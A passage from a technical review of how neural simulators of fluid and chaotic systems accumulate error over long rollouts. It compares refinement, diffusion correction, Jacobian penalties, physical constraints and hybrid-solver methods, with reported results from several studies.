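PDE-Refiner did worse than plain one-step training on all three flows. Squared error heavily penalizes sharp detail in slightly wrong places, and on the flow near the speed of sound, PDE-Refiner did relatively better on a learned measure of visual similarity. But its energy spectra for that flow were also inaccurate, so the choice of measure doesn't fully explain its poor results.

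Kohl and colleagues then tried fifteen combinations of the number of passes and the minimum noise, training one network for each. On turbulence, seven combinations had errors between 4.7 and 7.0, far better than one-step training, and the other eight did worse than one-step training. Results also varied between training runs. The setting used for the turbulence column had an error of 4.9 in this search but averaged 121 over two trained networks. No combination beat one-step training on the flow near the speed of sound.

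PDE-Refiner is more sensitive to the minimum noise on the turbulence data than on the KS equation, where it tolerated a tenfold range. All six turbulence settings with a minimum noise variance of 10⁻⁶ or less did worse than one-step training, although the best values for the KS equation lie in that range. The turbulence data are flat slices through a three-dimensional flow, so one slice doesn't determine the next, and the first prediction is bound to contain large errors. A plausible reason for the poor results is that when these errors are much larger than the noise, the prediction no longer resembles the examples used to train the denoising passes.

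Another problem is that the refined fields can be too weak across the whole spectrum, as *PDESpectralRefiner* (Luo, 2025) found on the Navier-Stokes equations, which govern ordinary fluids. Luo scales each wave by its own factor before adding the noise, so that the noise hides some wavelengths more than others. This reduced both the one-step and rollout errors, but the factors have to suit the equation, which adds more settings to tune.

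Refinement can also lose its advantage as the rollout gets longer. *Controlling Transient Amplification Improves Long-horizon Rollouts* (2026) tested PDE-Refiner, trained on trajectories of 200 steps, on the Korteweg-de Vries equation, which describes waves in shallow water. At step 1,000, PDE-Refiner's normalised squared error was 0.012, compared with 0.38 for a plain U-Net. From about step 2,000, a U-Net trained with a penalty on error amplification was more accurate than PDE-Refiner. Refinement makes each new error smaller, but its loss does not directly limit how fast old errors grow.

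Calling a conventional solver for some steps may reduce accumulated error more than refining every step. In *Model-Agnostic Knowledge Guided Correction for Improved Neural Surrogate Rollout* (2025), a method called HyPER ran a solver for about 30% of the steps of a two-dimensional flow. Its accumulated error was on average 68% lower than that of six purely neural models, including PDE-Refiner.

The benefit of a correction stage also depends heavily on the data. *ARC-STAR* (2026) adds correction networks to trained models. The same type of correction lowered one model's mean error by 88.2%, 41.0% and 1.5% on three sets of fluid simulations. In two cases, a version that corrects the field block by block increased the long-rollout error when applied to every block.

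### Flow-matching refiners

Several newer refiners use flow matching, a relative of diffusion. The network learns a velocity that carries a noisy sample to a clean one along a nearly straight path, and a short numerical integration follows that path. *FlowRefiner* (Dai, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to three-dimensional turbulence on a grid of 128 × 128 × 128 cells.

Dai and colleagues make three objections to PDE-Refiner. First, the formula σ_k = σ_min^(k/K) ties the noise in the first pass to the number of passes, K. With the σ_min used for KS, the first pass has noise of 0.00045 if K = 1, 0.076 if K = 3 and 0.38 if K = 8, so adding passes also makes the first one harder. FlowRefiner keeps the noise between 0.01 and 0.001 for any K. Dai and colleagues also object that the network has to switch between predicting a state and predicting noise, and that fresh noise at every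 step accumulates over the rollout.

The last two objections also apply partly to FlowRefiner, because it too adds fresh noise before each pass, and its training target in those passes is −ε, the added noise with its sign reversed. The experiments support the first objection better. Two passes with the fixed noise range lowered the error over the first five time steps from 0.077 without refinement to 0.071, while three other noise schedules raised it to between 0.090 and 0.092.

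FlowRefiner was much more accurate than PDE-Refiner in this test, but little of the difference came from refinement. Over the first five steps, PDE-Refiner's combined error across the four predicted fields was about 0.121, and FlowRefiner's best was 0.069. FlowRefiner's network reached 0.077 without any refinement. Over the 15-step rollout, the error grew by about 52% with refinement and 56% without it. Dai and colleagues conclude that refinement mainly improves the initial predictions and hardly changes how errors spread.

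They also tried to make the predicted velocity exactly divergence-free, so that fluid neither appears nor disappears, by removing the part that violates this condition. The velocity error rose from 0.084 to 0.360. This suggests that the stored data don't satisfy the condition in the form the correction assumes, because if the true field did, removing the violating part from a prediction could only bring it closer to the truth. They instead attribute the increase to the way flow matching adds noise, which seems unlikely.

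*ReAl* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which uses measurements of real flows, freezes an existing one-step model and trains a small flow-matching network to generate the difference between the model's prediction and the true next state. Each call predicts ten frames. On the flow around a controlled cylinder, the refiner lowered the error in the first ten frames from 0.0100 to 0.0093. By the fifth block of ten, the random details it added had accumulated, and it raised the error from 0.0227 to 0.0243.

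Xu and colleagues correct this with a second training stage on the refiner's own rollouts. They generate four rollouts from the same starting state with different noise, score them by their error in the fifth block, and adjust the refiner towards the corrections made in the better ones. This lowered the error to 0.0200 in the fifth block and 0.0084 in the first. When they compared refiners trained by scoring the first, fifth or tenth block, each had the lowest error of the three on the block used for its scoring.

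The refiner can greatly reduce error growth when the original model is unstable. For one model of the flow around a wing section, the error grew 1,360-fold over 200 frames without a refiner, 44.5-fold with one, and 10.9-fold after the second training stage.

Xu and colleagues also split the error by wavelength. After 100 frames, the error energy in the longest waves was 63% of the true energy without a refiner, 30% with one and 29% after the second stage. In the shortest waves, it was 150%, 121% and 108%. A prediction with no short waves would have an error of 100%, so the added detail was still less accurate, point by point, than a smooth field. By frame 100, refinement had reduced the error proportionally most at large scales.

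## Can a diffusion model bring a drifting rollout back?

A diffusion model can keep a rollout realistic for tens of thousands of steps, but it cannot return the rollout to the true trajectory. Some researchers use the diffusion model as the simulator, so that it generates every new state. Others use diffusion correction, in which a fast network predicts each state and the diffusion model repairs the prediction when it starts to look unrealistic.

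### Generating every state

Kohl and colleagues call their full diffusion model ACDM, for autoregressive conditional diffusion model. At each time step, it starts from pure noise and removes the noise over 20 to 100 passes. In every pass, the network also receives the two previous states, called the condition, so that the new state continues the same flow.

A diffusion model can still drift even though it generates each state from noise. During a rollout it is conditioned on its own previous output, so it is subject to the same distribution shift as any other learned simulator. That output also carries earlier errors forward. Over a short time step the next state is almost the same as the current one, so a network that receives the current state without added noise can do well in training by copying most of it.

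ACDM therefore adds noise to the condition too, and reduces it together with the noise in the new state. In the early passes, the noise hides all but the strongest features of the previous states. Weaker details become visible late, when much of the new state is already in place. To test whether this matters, Kohl and colleagues trained a version with no noise in the condition. The table gives the mean squared error over whole rollouts, and the units differ between rows.

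| Test | Clean condition | Noisy condition |
|---|---|---|
| Wake behind a cylinder, slow flow (× 10⁻⁴) | 0.9 | 1.7 |
| Wake behind a cylinder, fast flow (× 10⁻⁵) | 5.6 | 0.8 |
| Near the speed of sound, within the training range (× 10⁻³) | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| Near the speed of sound, outside it (× 10⁻³) | 4.1 | 2.3 |
| Turbulence (× 10⁻²) | 18.3 | 3.7 |

On turbulence, the clean version had five times the error of the noisy version, not far below the one-step U-Net's error of 26. It did better than the noisy version on the slow wake, but the results there varied so much between runs that the difference may be chance. In longer rollouts of flow near the speed of sound, the noisy version's flow kept shedding vortices, while the clean version behaved like the plain U-Net, which mostly settled into a steady average flow without vortices.

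In every training run, ACDM also stayed stable for 200,000 steps on the wake and on the flow near the speed of sound. A U-Net with unrolled training did too, so this kind of stability does not require a diffusion model. On turbulence, ACDM removed too much fine-scale energy.

### Forgetting errors and forgetting the truth

Noise on the condition also hides correct information, as noise injection does. In the earlier example of a single number x that never changes and has variance 1 across the training data, a network trained on squared error makes the signal fade. A diffusion model avoids the fading by drawing a random value from those compatible with its noisy input:

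new value = b(x + η) + ξ,  with b = 1/(1 + σ²)

Here η is the noise on the condition, with standard deviation σ, and ξ is a fresh random number with variance σ²/(1 + σ²). The new value again has variance exactly 1, so the rollout neither shrinks nor grows.

Even so, the rollout loses information about its true starting value as fast as it loses errors. The correlation with that value falls to 37% after 100 steps with σ = 0.1, and to 11% within ten steps with σ = 0.5. Large eddies again lose this information more slowly than a single number does.

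The noise level is partly guesswork. *Lazy Diffusion* (Sambamurthy and Chattopadhyay, 2025) adds noise to the condition during training, at about 1.5 times the model's root-mean-square error. At any one grid point, half of the perturbations are smaller than a typical error and half are larger. Across the whole grid of 65,536 points, however, the total perturbation is almost always about 1.5 times the expected error, so the model trains mainly on inputs worse than its own first predictions.

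They also found a reason diffusion models lose fine detail. In turbulence, energy falls steeply with wavenumber, while Gaussian noise has the same strength at every wavenumber. With a standard schedule, the noise therefore overwhelms the small eddies early in the noising process, and the network gets little training in restoring them. Their schedule adds about three quarters of the noise in the last fifth of the process. It gave more realistic spectra and steadier rollouts on forced two-dimensional turbulence and on surface currents in the Gulf of Mexico, where the rollouts covered 1,000 days.

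### Correcting a fast simulator

The Thermalizer of Pedersen and colleagues uses an ordinary network for prediction and adds a separate diffusion model. This model trains on single snapshots, so it learns what a real flow looks like but not how one state leads to the next. An additional output of the diffusion model estimates how much noise a state contains, on a scale of 1,000 levels.

Each step of the rollout then goes as follows:

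1. The fast simulator predicts the next state.
2. The diffusion network estimates the noise level of that state.
3. If the estimate does not exceed a threshold, s_init, the rollout continues unchanged.
4. If it does, the procedure adds Gaussian noise of the estimated level and then removes noise level by level, down to a lower threshold, s_stop.

The simulator's errors are not Gaussian, and the added noise partly covers them with the kind of disturbance the diffusion model has learned to remove. Only a little noise is added. For the U-Net on Kolmogorov flow, the best thresholds were levels 7 and 4. In the usual form of the noise schedule used, level 7 corresponds to noise of about 2% of the field's normal variation.

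Corrections can also be rare. On the two-layer rotating fluid (quasigeostrophic flow), the U-Net needed about 140 denoising steps in a rollout of 10,000 steps. With thresholds of 9 and 4, each correction takes at least six denoising steps, so the procedure corrected the rollout at most about 23 times, or once every 430 rollout steps on average.

Pedersen and colleagues justify the correction with the data-processing inequality, which states that applying the same procedure to two distributions cannot make them easier to tell apart. Adding noise to true states and then removing it perfectly leaves their distribution unchanged, so doing the same to the rollout's states can't move their distribution further from the true one. The argument assumes a perfect denoiser and concerns only the distribution, so it would also hold for a procedure that replaced each state with an unrelated real one.

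In the tests, all the corrected rollouts stayed stable for 10,000 steps, and longer runs were still stable after 100,000. Their autocorrelation was close to the solver's, so the corrections did not noticeably change how the flow evolves. On quasigeostrophic flow, however, the corrected rollouts had consistently less kinetic energy than the solver's after 100,000 steps.

The correction has to come early, because after 10,000 uncorrected steps the states were so unlike real flows that the noise estimates became unreliable. The thresholds also matter a great deal, and Pedersen and colleagues had to find them by brute-force search for each pairing of simulator and diffusion model.

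### The trade-off between the next step and the long run

Liu, Zanna and Bruna (2026), in *Towards Infinitely Long Neural Simulations*, separate the error in a model's individual steps from the error in its long-run distribution. They define both for a system with a finite number of states. Let M_i be the list of probabilities for what follows state i, and let μ_i be the share of time that the system spends in state i. Hats mark the model's versions, and D measures the difference between two distributions:

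transition error = μ_1 D(M_1, M̂_1) + μ_2 D(M_2, M̂_2) + …

long-run error = D(μ, μ̂)

Suppose that calm weather turns stormy with a probability of 0.001 per step, and that a storm ends with a probability of 0.009 per step. Storms then fill 10% of the time. If a model gets only the first probability wrong, using 0.002, each step is almost right, but storms fill 18% of the time. A second model ignores the current weather and draws a storm with a probability of 10% at every step. It gets the long-run share of storms exactly right, but its storms last about one step on average, compared with 111 in the true system.

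The amount of noise added to the condition, which is the previous state, determines how much the model can use it. With no noise, the model learns to approximate the true transition probabilities, and with so much noise that the previous state is unrecoverable, it can only draw from the long-run distribution. Liu and colleagues show that the most accurate single step always requires a noise-free condition, because noise can only remove information about the next state. But a noise-free condition also retains every error from earlier steps.

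Perfect models do not face this trade-off, since a model with exactly the right transition probabilities also has the right long-run distribution. Any real network has to settle somewhere between the two aims. GenCast, a diffusion model for weather, uses a clean condition. ACDM lowers the noise in the condition and in the new state together, and the Thermalizer ignores the previous state altogether. (The related-work section in Liu and colleagues swaps the citations for GenCast and ACDM.)

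### A model that chooses its own noise level

Liu and colleagues' self-refining model, SNS, estimates how much noise the condition needs at each step. It trains on pairs of consecutive true states and adds a separate random amount of noise to each. The network learns to estimate the noise in both states as well as the two noise levels. In a rollout, it works alongside a fast simulator:

1. The simulator predicts the new state from the previous one.
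2. The SNS network looks at both states and estimates a noise level for each.
3. The procedure adds Gaussian noise of these levels to the two states.
4. It denoises the previous state, using the noisy new state as context.
5. It denoises the new state, using the repaired previous state as context, and passes the result back to the simulator.

If the previous state looks clean, it receives little noise and strongly constrains the new one. If it has drifted, it receives more noise, which obscures it and makes the network rely more on what it has learned about real flows. SNS needs no search for thresholds, which is its main practical advantage over the Thermalizer. It also checks whether the new state plausibly follows from the old one, while the Thermalizer only checks whether the new state looks real.

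Liu and colleagues prove that the order of the two denoising stages makes no difference if the network estimates the noise perfectly. In practice, repairing the previous state first worked best, and they suspect this is because the network's estimates contain errors.

### What the SNS tests found

Liu and colleagues ran SNS for 15,000 steps on Kolmogorov flow and 20,000 on quasigeostrophic flow, and the corrected rollouts kept realistic energy spectra in both. The uncorrected simulator drifted away from realistic flow. In one comparison it was accurate over the first 250 steps, but by step 30,000 its values had overflowed to NaN (not a number).

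On Kolmogorov flow, the Thermalizer's spectra were about as good as SNS's. SNS did better on two measures of how the flow changes over time, the autocorrelation and the average rate of change between steps, as one would expect since it takes the previous state into account. ACDM stayed stable but produced fields that were too smooth, with errors in the large structures.

Liu and colleagues did not fully tune the other methods, so the comparison with them is weak evidence. ACDM used 200 diffusion steps, while SNS and the Thermalizer trained with 1,000 noise levels. On quasigeostrophic flow, ACDM could not produce coherent states, and the public Thermalizer code stopped because a built-in safeguard rejects very high noise estimates. Pedersen and colleagues had run the Thermalizer for 100,000 steps on their own version of this flow, so its failure here may come from the different configuration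 and the lack of tuning.

SNS also failed on quasigeostrophic flow at first. It worked after Liu and colleagues added attention layers to the network, which let distant parts of the field influence each other. A variant with the original network also worked when it received a clean state from 100 steps earlier. Liu and colleagues did not make comparable changes to the other methods.

Liu and colleagues judged long-run quality by spectra and temporal statistics, and they call the choice of a proper measure an open problem. They averaged the spectra over 20 rollouts for Kolmogorov flow but only five for quasigeostrophic flow. All the results depend on a fast simulator. SNS can in principle generate states from pure noise, but this took too much computation for long runs.

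### Realistic is not the same as correct

Suppose a rollout puts a large eddy in the wrong place, but the flow around it is normal. The Thermalizer will estimate a low noise level and leave the state unchanged, because nothing in the state shows that the eddy belongs somewhere else. SNS can compare the state with its predecessor, but the two will agree if the eddy was already misplaced in the earlier state.

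Diffusion correction extends the stable horizon but does little for the accurate one. In tests by Pedersen and colleagues, the error relative to the solver still rose early, but correction then kept it at that level to the end of the rollout. Correction may even shorten the accurate horizon slightly, because it adds random detail.

This is acceptable for climate statistics, provided they are right. *The Dynamic-Probabilistic Consistency Gap in Chaotic Surrogate Modeling* (2026) requires a surrogate to reproduce the Lyapunov exponents as well as the attractor and the time spent in each part of it. Spectra and autocorrelation test only some of these properties. A Lyapunov exponent would be particularly informative here, because a correction that pulls different states towards the same typical flow could make the simulation less chaotic than the real system. Neither Pedersen and colleagues nor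 Liu and colleagues reports one.

### Using disagreement to choose the step length

*DiffusionRollout* tries to keep bad states out of the rollout. Its diffusion model predicts six future states at once. Accepting all six before the next call reduces the number of calls, but the next prediction is then conditioned on less accurate states, because the later states in a block tend to be worse. Accepting only the first gives a more accurate condition but requires six times as many calls, each with its own error.

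The method draws two samples of the six states (five worked no better) and measures the spread between them at each time. It accepts states up to the last one whose spread is below a threshold, and always accepts at least one. Across four systems, the correlation between spread and actual error ranged from 0.81 to 0.94.

The table shows the relative error over rollouts of about 100 steps. The baseline, labelled PDE-Refiner in the paper, uses the same network and weights but a fixed step length, so the comparison isolates the effect of adapting that length.

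| System | Worst fixed length | Best fixed length | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacting chemicals | 0.462 | 0.406 | 0.391 |
| Turbulent radiative layer | 0.330 | 0.321 | 0.307 |
| Separating mixture | 0.289 | 0.267 | 0.254 |
| Anisotropic diffusion | 0.048 | 0.027 | 0.026 |

The adaptive method lowered the error by 4% to 5% compared with the best fixed length, but it needs a suitable threshold, which ranged from 0.32 to 5 across the four systems. A user who has to search for the threshold could search for the best fixed length instead and lose little accuracy. On the radiative layer, training the network as a diffusion model mattered far more than the adaptive method did. The same network trained on squared error scored 0.849 there.

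Other experiments support the use of spread as a warning sign. After 50 steps of Kolmogorov flow, the diffusion models in *Generative Neural Operators through Diffusion Last Layer* (2026) had the largest spread roughly where their predictions were worst. Kohl and colleagues saw ACDM's samples differ most around vortices and shock waves, which are also the hardest features to predict. But spread can't reveal an error that all samples share, such as a front that always moves too slowly.

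### Rare events and conserved quantities

A diffusion model learns which states are normal, so it may treat a real but unusual state as an error. This matters because long-run simulators are built partly to estimate the probability of extreme events, as *Hierarchical Implicit Neural Emulators* (2025) points out.

In theory, correction need not make extreme states rarer. If a perfect diffusion model adds noise to true states and removes it again, some extreme states become ordinary and some ordinary ones become extreme, but the overall frequencies stay the same. The Thermalizer, however, changes only states that look noisier than a set threshold. If extreme states exceed that threshold more often than ordinary ones do, correction will turn more extreme states into ordinary ones than the reverse, making extremes rarer.

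The damage probably depends on the size of the feature, with small, sharp features at greater risk than large eddies. In the linear case, denoising keeps the same share of a component as noise injection does, s²/(s² + σ²), where s is the component's normal strength and σ is the noise level. With 2% noise, a large-scale pattern with a normal strength of 1 keeps 99.96% of its amplitude, even when it is unusually strong. A fine-scale component with a normal strength of 2% keeps only half.

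Some events will be missing from the training data. Pedersen and colleagues trained the Thermalizer on 450,000 snapshots. If an event occurs in one in a million states and the snapshots are independent, there is a 64% chance that no snapshot contains it.

The published tests would hardly detect such losses. If one state in 10,000 has ten times the usual energy, it contributes only about 0.1% of the average, so its disappearance would not visibly change a spectrum. A better test would compare how often the solver and the corrected rollout exceed a high threshold. Neither Pedersen and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues ran this test, so the risk to rare events is plausible but has not been measured.

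Conserved quantities raise a similar problem. If total mass varies between 90 and 110 units across the training simulations, a rollout that drifts from 100 to 105 still looks normal, and a model given only single snapshots has no information about the starting mass. SNS compares each state with the previous one, but a slow bias is hard to detect over a single step.

The fluid tests provide little evidence about whether correction violates conservation laws. Both studies represent the flow by its vorticity, and the velocity computed from vorticity is automatically divergence-free, so even a bad correction can't create or destroy fluid. Kolmogorov flow doesn't conserve energy, because forcing adds it and friction removes it. The energy deficit on quasigeostrophic flow is the closest thing to evidence of harm, but it could come from the simulator as well as the correction.

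Even quantities that should stay constant can drift in a diffusion rollout. ACDM outputs the simulation parameters, such as the Mach number, along with the flow. Kohl and colleagues overwrite these with the known values at every step to prevent drift, and do the same for the other networks they compare. This works for any quantity the user knows and can set directly. For others, the training can include a penalty or a reward. Xu and colleagues suggest scoring their refiner's rollouts on divergence or kinetic energy as well as final error. *Divergence-Free Diffusion Models for Incompressible Fluid Flows* (2026) is about diffusion models that respect one such constraint, zero divergence.

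*Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts* (2026) also corrects a conserved quantity, but without a diffusion model, in networks that keep a compressed internal state and decode images from it. The method finds a combination of internal values that should stay constant and moves the state back whenever that combination drifts. This reduced image error over 50 steps by 2.9%, 3.3% and 3.5% in three models of frictionless systems. These gains may be optimistic, because the paper used the same trajectories to find the constant and to test the correction. Random constraints of the same kind usually made predictions worse, but in one of the three models the improvement was not clearly specific to the constant the method found.

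## Can the model or the time step be built so that errors do not grow?

In a chaotic system, errors have to grow, so a realistic aim is a model that amplifies them no faster than the physics does. Many networks amplify them much faster, such as the KS networks, which did so at roughly 500 times the physical rate. Designers can try to remove this excess by changing the network, the equations around it or the time step, but a constraint strong enough to remove it may also suppress error growth that belongs to the real system.

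### Transient amplification

If every eigenvalue of a model's Jacobian is below 1, a small error eventually dies out, but it may grow a great deal first. Consider a system of two numbers in which each step gives

x' = 0.9x + 5y
y' = 0.9y

Its Jacobian is the matrix [[0.9, 5], [0, 0.9]], and both eigenvalues are 0.9. An error in x alone shrinks by 10% per step. An error of 1 in y shrinks at the same rate, but at every step it also adds five times its current size to x. After n steps, the error in x is

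5n × 0.9^(n−1)

This peaks at 19.4 around step 9 and falls below 1 only at step 55. A rollout also adds new errors at every step. If each step adds ε to y, the error in x eventually levels off at 500ε, whereas the eigenvalue alone would give ε/(1 − 0.9), or 10ε.

Such matrices are non-normal, meaning that JᵀJ and JJᵀ differ. A normal matrix stretches errors along perpendicular directions and multiplies the size of any error by at most the magnitude of its largest eigenvalue. In a rollout, the Jacobian also changes from state to state, so the directions of growth can rotate. They stay fixed if all the Jacobians are normal and commute, meaning that the order in which they are multiplied does not matter.

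In *Controlling Transient Amplification Improves Long-horizon Rollouts*, Pervez and Locatello add two penalties to the one-step loss:

normality penalty = ‖JᵀJv − JJᵀv‖²
commutator penalty = ‖J₂J₁v − J₁J₂v‖²

Here v is a random vector, and J₁ and J₂ are the Jacobians of the step in the network's compressed internal representation, evaluated at two consecutive states. Automatic differentiation computes the products without computing the full matrices. The trained model runs exactly as before.

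One test used the Korteweg-de Vries equation, which isn't chaotic, so long-run drift comes mainly from the network. The models trained on 200-step trajectories of single waves and then predicted up to three colliding waves. The table gives the normalised squared error.

| Step | U-Net | PDE-Refiner | U-Net with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.0002 | 0.0038 | 0.016 |
| 200 | 0.021 | 0.011 | 0.021 |
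| 1,000 | 0.40 | 0.066 | 0.025 |
| 5,000 | 1.8 | 0.38 | 0.061 |

With the penalties, the error was about 80 times larger at step 50 than without them, but 30 times smaller by step 5,000. On a chaotic two-dimensional flow, the penalised network's error after 200 steps was a ninth of that of the plain U-Net, whose vortices had grown to several times their natural strength. On weekly sea surface temperatures, the penalties cut the average error over a seven-year rollout by two-thirds.

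The theory behind the method is weaker than these results. Pervez and Locatello prove a bound on error growth, but they assume that every Jacobian has a norm below 1, so each step shrinks any error and transient growth cannot occur. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the example matrix, whose norm is about 5.2, or an accurate model of a chaotic system.

Neither penalty forbids eigenvalues above 1, so a penalised model can still be chaotic. A network can also lower both penalties by shrinking its Jacobian, J. Halving J cuts each penalty to a sixteenth, so some of the gain may come from ordinary damping. Real flows can also be non-normal, and the idea of transient growth comes from the study of fluid stability. A perfectly normal model of such a flow would be wrong.

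### Shrinking the Jacobian or matching it

Noise injection already acts as an implicit penalty on the size of the Jacobian. A uniform penalty of this kind tends to smooth out shocks, where a small change in the input should produce a large change in the output. Nie and Suzuki (2026), in *Jacobian-Adaptive Weighting for Stability*, therefore let the penalty vary across the domain. At each point, the loss is

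½e^(−s₁) × (error)² + ½e^(−s₂) × ‖J‖² + ½(s₁ + s₂)

A small additional network outputs s₁ and s₂. Raising s₂ relaxes the Jacobian penalty at that point but increases the last term.

The loss is lowest when e^(s₁) equals the squared error and e^(s₂) equals ‖J‖². It then becomes log(error) + log‖J‖ + 1, so halving the sensitivity ‖J‖ at a point lowers the loss as much as halving the prediction error there. Training therefore strongly favors damping the flow.

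On the Burgers equation, the relative error after 200 steps was 14.9% with the adaptive penalty, 20.3% with a uniform one and 25.0% with none. Spectral normalisation, which caps how much each layer can stretch its input, had the largest error, 30.3%.

The damping was clear in the flow around a cylinder, where the adaptive penalty alone froze the changing flow and made its kinetic energy decay. Nie and Suzuki then combined the penalty with unrolled training over five steps, which penalises this fading. At a higher Reynolds number than in training (a less viscous flow), the combination had a relative error of 0.106 at step 200. The same unrolled training gave an error of 0.707 without the penalty and 0.431 with spectral normalisation.

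Another option is to train the network to have the right Jacobian instead of a small one. Behroozi, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity-Constrained Neural Operators for Data-Efficient Forward and Inverse Modeling*, compute the solver's derivatives and penalise the network when its own derivatives differ from them. If the true system amplifies an error in some direction, the network should too. The full Jacobian of a single 64 by 64 field has almost 17 million entries, so each training step uses only a random sample of its rows.

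A test of derivative matching used a simplified turbulence model in which extra viscosity represents the effect of the eddies. The networks trained on the first 12.5 seconds and then ran to 25 seconds. Matching the solver's derivatives lowered an FNO's final rollout error from 0.276 to 0.086. Errors still accumulated, but more slowly. The extra viscosity probably makes this flow less chaotic, so the result is weak evidence about strongly chaotic systems. The method also needs a solver that can supply derivatives, which rules out training on observations alone.

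A network's derivatives are reliable only near its training data. *A neural operator framework for data-driven discovery of stability and receptivity* (2026) reports on networks trained on one of the two lobes of the Lorenz attractor, a standard chaotic system with three variables. Their Jacobians were much more accurate in the region that the training data covered well.

*When are dynamical systems learned from time series data statistically accurate?* (2024) proves that matching Jacobians as well as next states can give a model the right long-run statistics. The proof uses shadowing, which means that a rollout with small errors at every step stays close to some exact trajectory of the true system. If that trajectory is typical of the system, its averages are right, and so are the model's. But in some systems the shadowing trajectory is usually atypical, and models trained to match Jacobians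 still had the wrong statistics there.

### Building in physical laws

Many systems with friction are dissipative, which means that every trajectory eventually enters a bounded region and stays there. A common mathematical condition for this is

½ d‖u‖²/dt ≤ α − β‖u‖²

so the state shrinks whenever ‖u‖² exceeds α/β. A network that trains only on the attractor has no examples of this behaviour. Li, Liu-Schiaffini and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Dissipative Dynamics in Chaotic Systems*, supply some artificially. They draw random states u from a shell outside the attractor and train the network to output λu, with λ = 0.5 for Kolmogorov flow. As a further safeguard, they can blend the network with this shrinking rule:

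output = ρF(u) + (1 − ρ)λu

The weight ρ is close to 1 for states of normal size and falls towards 0 for very large ones, so the states in the rollout cannot grow without bound.

In a turbulent Kolmogorov flow, a model without the additional training blew up when its starting state lay slightly off the attractor, while the dissipative model returned to the attractor. In a more turbulent case, the dissipative model recovered from a perturbation of order 10,000, while the ordinary model did not recover from one of order 10. *ECO* (2025) also guarantees that rollouts stay bounded, by constraining energy.

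This constraint acts only on states outside a bounded region that contains the attractor, so it leaves chaos on the attractor largely intact. It also does little about ordinary drift, because the attractor is a small part of that region. A flow can have a normal overall size but unphysical fine detail without triggering the constraint.

Conservation laws are a narrower constraint. A network can conserve mass exactly by predicting the flow between neighbouring cells, because whatever leaves one cell then enters the next. This prevents slow drift in the total mass without suppressing any real growth, since the true total doesn't change either. But on a 64 by 64 grid, it removes only one of 4,096 degrees of freedom, and errors that leave the total unchanged can grow as before. A constraint that doesn't fit the stored data can also do harm, as the divergence correction did in FlowRefiner.

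Researchers can also train a model to reproduce the system's invariant measure, the share of time it spends in each part of its attractor. *Training neural operators to preserve invariant measures of chaotic attractors* (2023) does this for FNOs trained on noisy data from the KS equation and Lorenz 96, a ring of coupled variables. Noise affects long-run averages less than it affects individual states, so the averages are a useful additional target. *Learning to Emulate Chaos* (2026) uses optimal transport, a way of measuring the distance between distributions.

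The invariant measure doesn't determine how one state leads to the next. *Learning Chaos In A Linear Way* (2025) warns that attention to long-run behaviour alone can significantly distort short-term predictions. Its model first contracts states towards the attractor and then advances them with a unitary map in a space of learned features. A unitary map preserves the distance between any two states, so it cannot amplify errors in the features, but it also cannot amplify real differences between states. With a finite number of features, repeating such a map produces only combinations of regular cycles, so it can imitate chaos only for a limited time.

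Lyapunov exponents directly test whether small perturbations grow and decay in a model as they do in the real system. *Watch your neighbors* (2026) compares these exponents for several training methods. With noisy data, ordinary training gave inaccurate exponents. DySLIM, which encourages the model to match the system's invariant measure, did better. The best results came from a method that also uses the motion of neighbouring states in the data, and so learns the local Jacobians.

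The negative exponents were the hardest to recover. They describe how quickly a state returns to the attractor, and the attractor is so thin in those directions that the data contain little information about them. A rollout depends on this return to the attractor to correct its own errors.

### Leaving part of each step to a solver

In hybrids such as the correction models of List and colleagues, the solver's equations cause much of the error growth, so errors should grow at closer to the physical rate.

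Most hybrids correct the state after the solver has advanced it. Wei, List and colleagues (2025), in *INC*, short for Indirect Neural Corrector, instead add the network's output to the equation as an additional force, which the solver includes in its step. They derive the effect of small mistakes in each design. Let ε_u be an error in the state and ε_s an error in the force. After one step,

error = (I + Δt·J)ε_u + Δt·ε_s

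An error in the force is multiplied by the time step Δt, while an error in the state enters in full. Wei and colleagues estimate that, over a rollout, a state error has about 1/Δt + L times the effect of a force error, where L is the Lipschitz constant of the equation's right-hand side. In their main Kuramoto–Sivashinsky test, with Δt = 0.01, this ratio is at least 100.

However, this comparison assumes that ε_u and ε_s are the same size. A force that acts for 0.01 time units must be 100 times as large as the change in state it produces. If the network predicts either one to within 1%, its error in the force is also 100 times as large, and the advantage cancels out. Once an error is in the state, later steps amplify it equally in both designs. The case for INC therefore depends on its experiments.

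Wei and colleagues' results mostly favour INC over correcting the solver's output directly. When they ran the KS equation for 5,000 steps, or about 4.5 Lyapunov times, INC's R² was 159% higher than direct correction's with a U-Net, but only about 3% higher with an FNO. In a second KS test, the time step was so large that the solver alone failed after 28 steps. Both hybrids ran to the end, with an R² of 0.78 for INC and 0.65 for direct correction. For a flow over a backward-facing step, INC lowered the error in the average velocity by 97%.

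One plausible reason is that the solver processes the correction together with the rest of the physics. In an incompressible flow, for example, its pressure calculation removes any part of the correction that would compress the fluid. Even training on a single step requires a differentiable solver. Wei and colleagues expect a smaller benefit in strongly damped problems, or with implicit solvers that are already stable at large time steps.

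### Taking fewer steps

A larger time step means fewer steps and so fewer new errors, but each prediction becomes harder. Suppose the error per step is a + c(Δt)², where a is a floor that the network cannot get below. If errors simply add up, the error per unit of time is

a/Δt + cΔt

With a = 0.0001 and c = 0.01, this is lowest at Δt = 0.1, where it equals 0.002. At Δt = 0.01 or Δt = 1, it is about five times as large.

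Li and colleagues found that error on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky (KS) equation was lowest at an intermediate time step. Chaos makes the next state hard to predict when the step is large, while at very small steps the network can learn to copy its input. Training the network to output only the change in state reduced the error at small steps but made no difference at large ones.

Like temporal bundling, a larger time step only reduces how often the network introduces new errors and how often it amplifies existing ones more than the physics would. The physical dynamics still amplify errors at the same rate.

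The extreme case is a network that takes the starting state and any time t and predicts u(t) directly. It never receives its own output, so feedback causes no distribution shift. But the network must then represent in a single prediction how differences between starting states grow over the whole interval. Two KS states that differ by 0.001 would differ by about 3 after 100 time units, and a network that cannot tell them apart at the start will predict an average of the possible outcomes. The method also has no tested way to predict beyond the longest time in the training data, except by feeding predictions back in.

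Despite its name, the autoregression-free neural operator of Zhang and colleagues still uses feedback. It encodes the starting state once, advances the compressed state z in repeated steps,

z(t + Δt) = z(t) + Δt·v(z(t))

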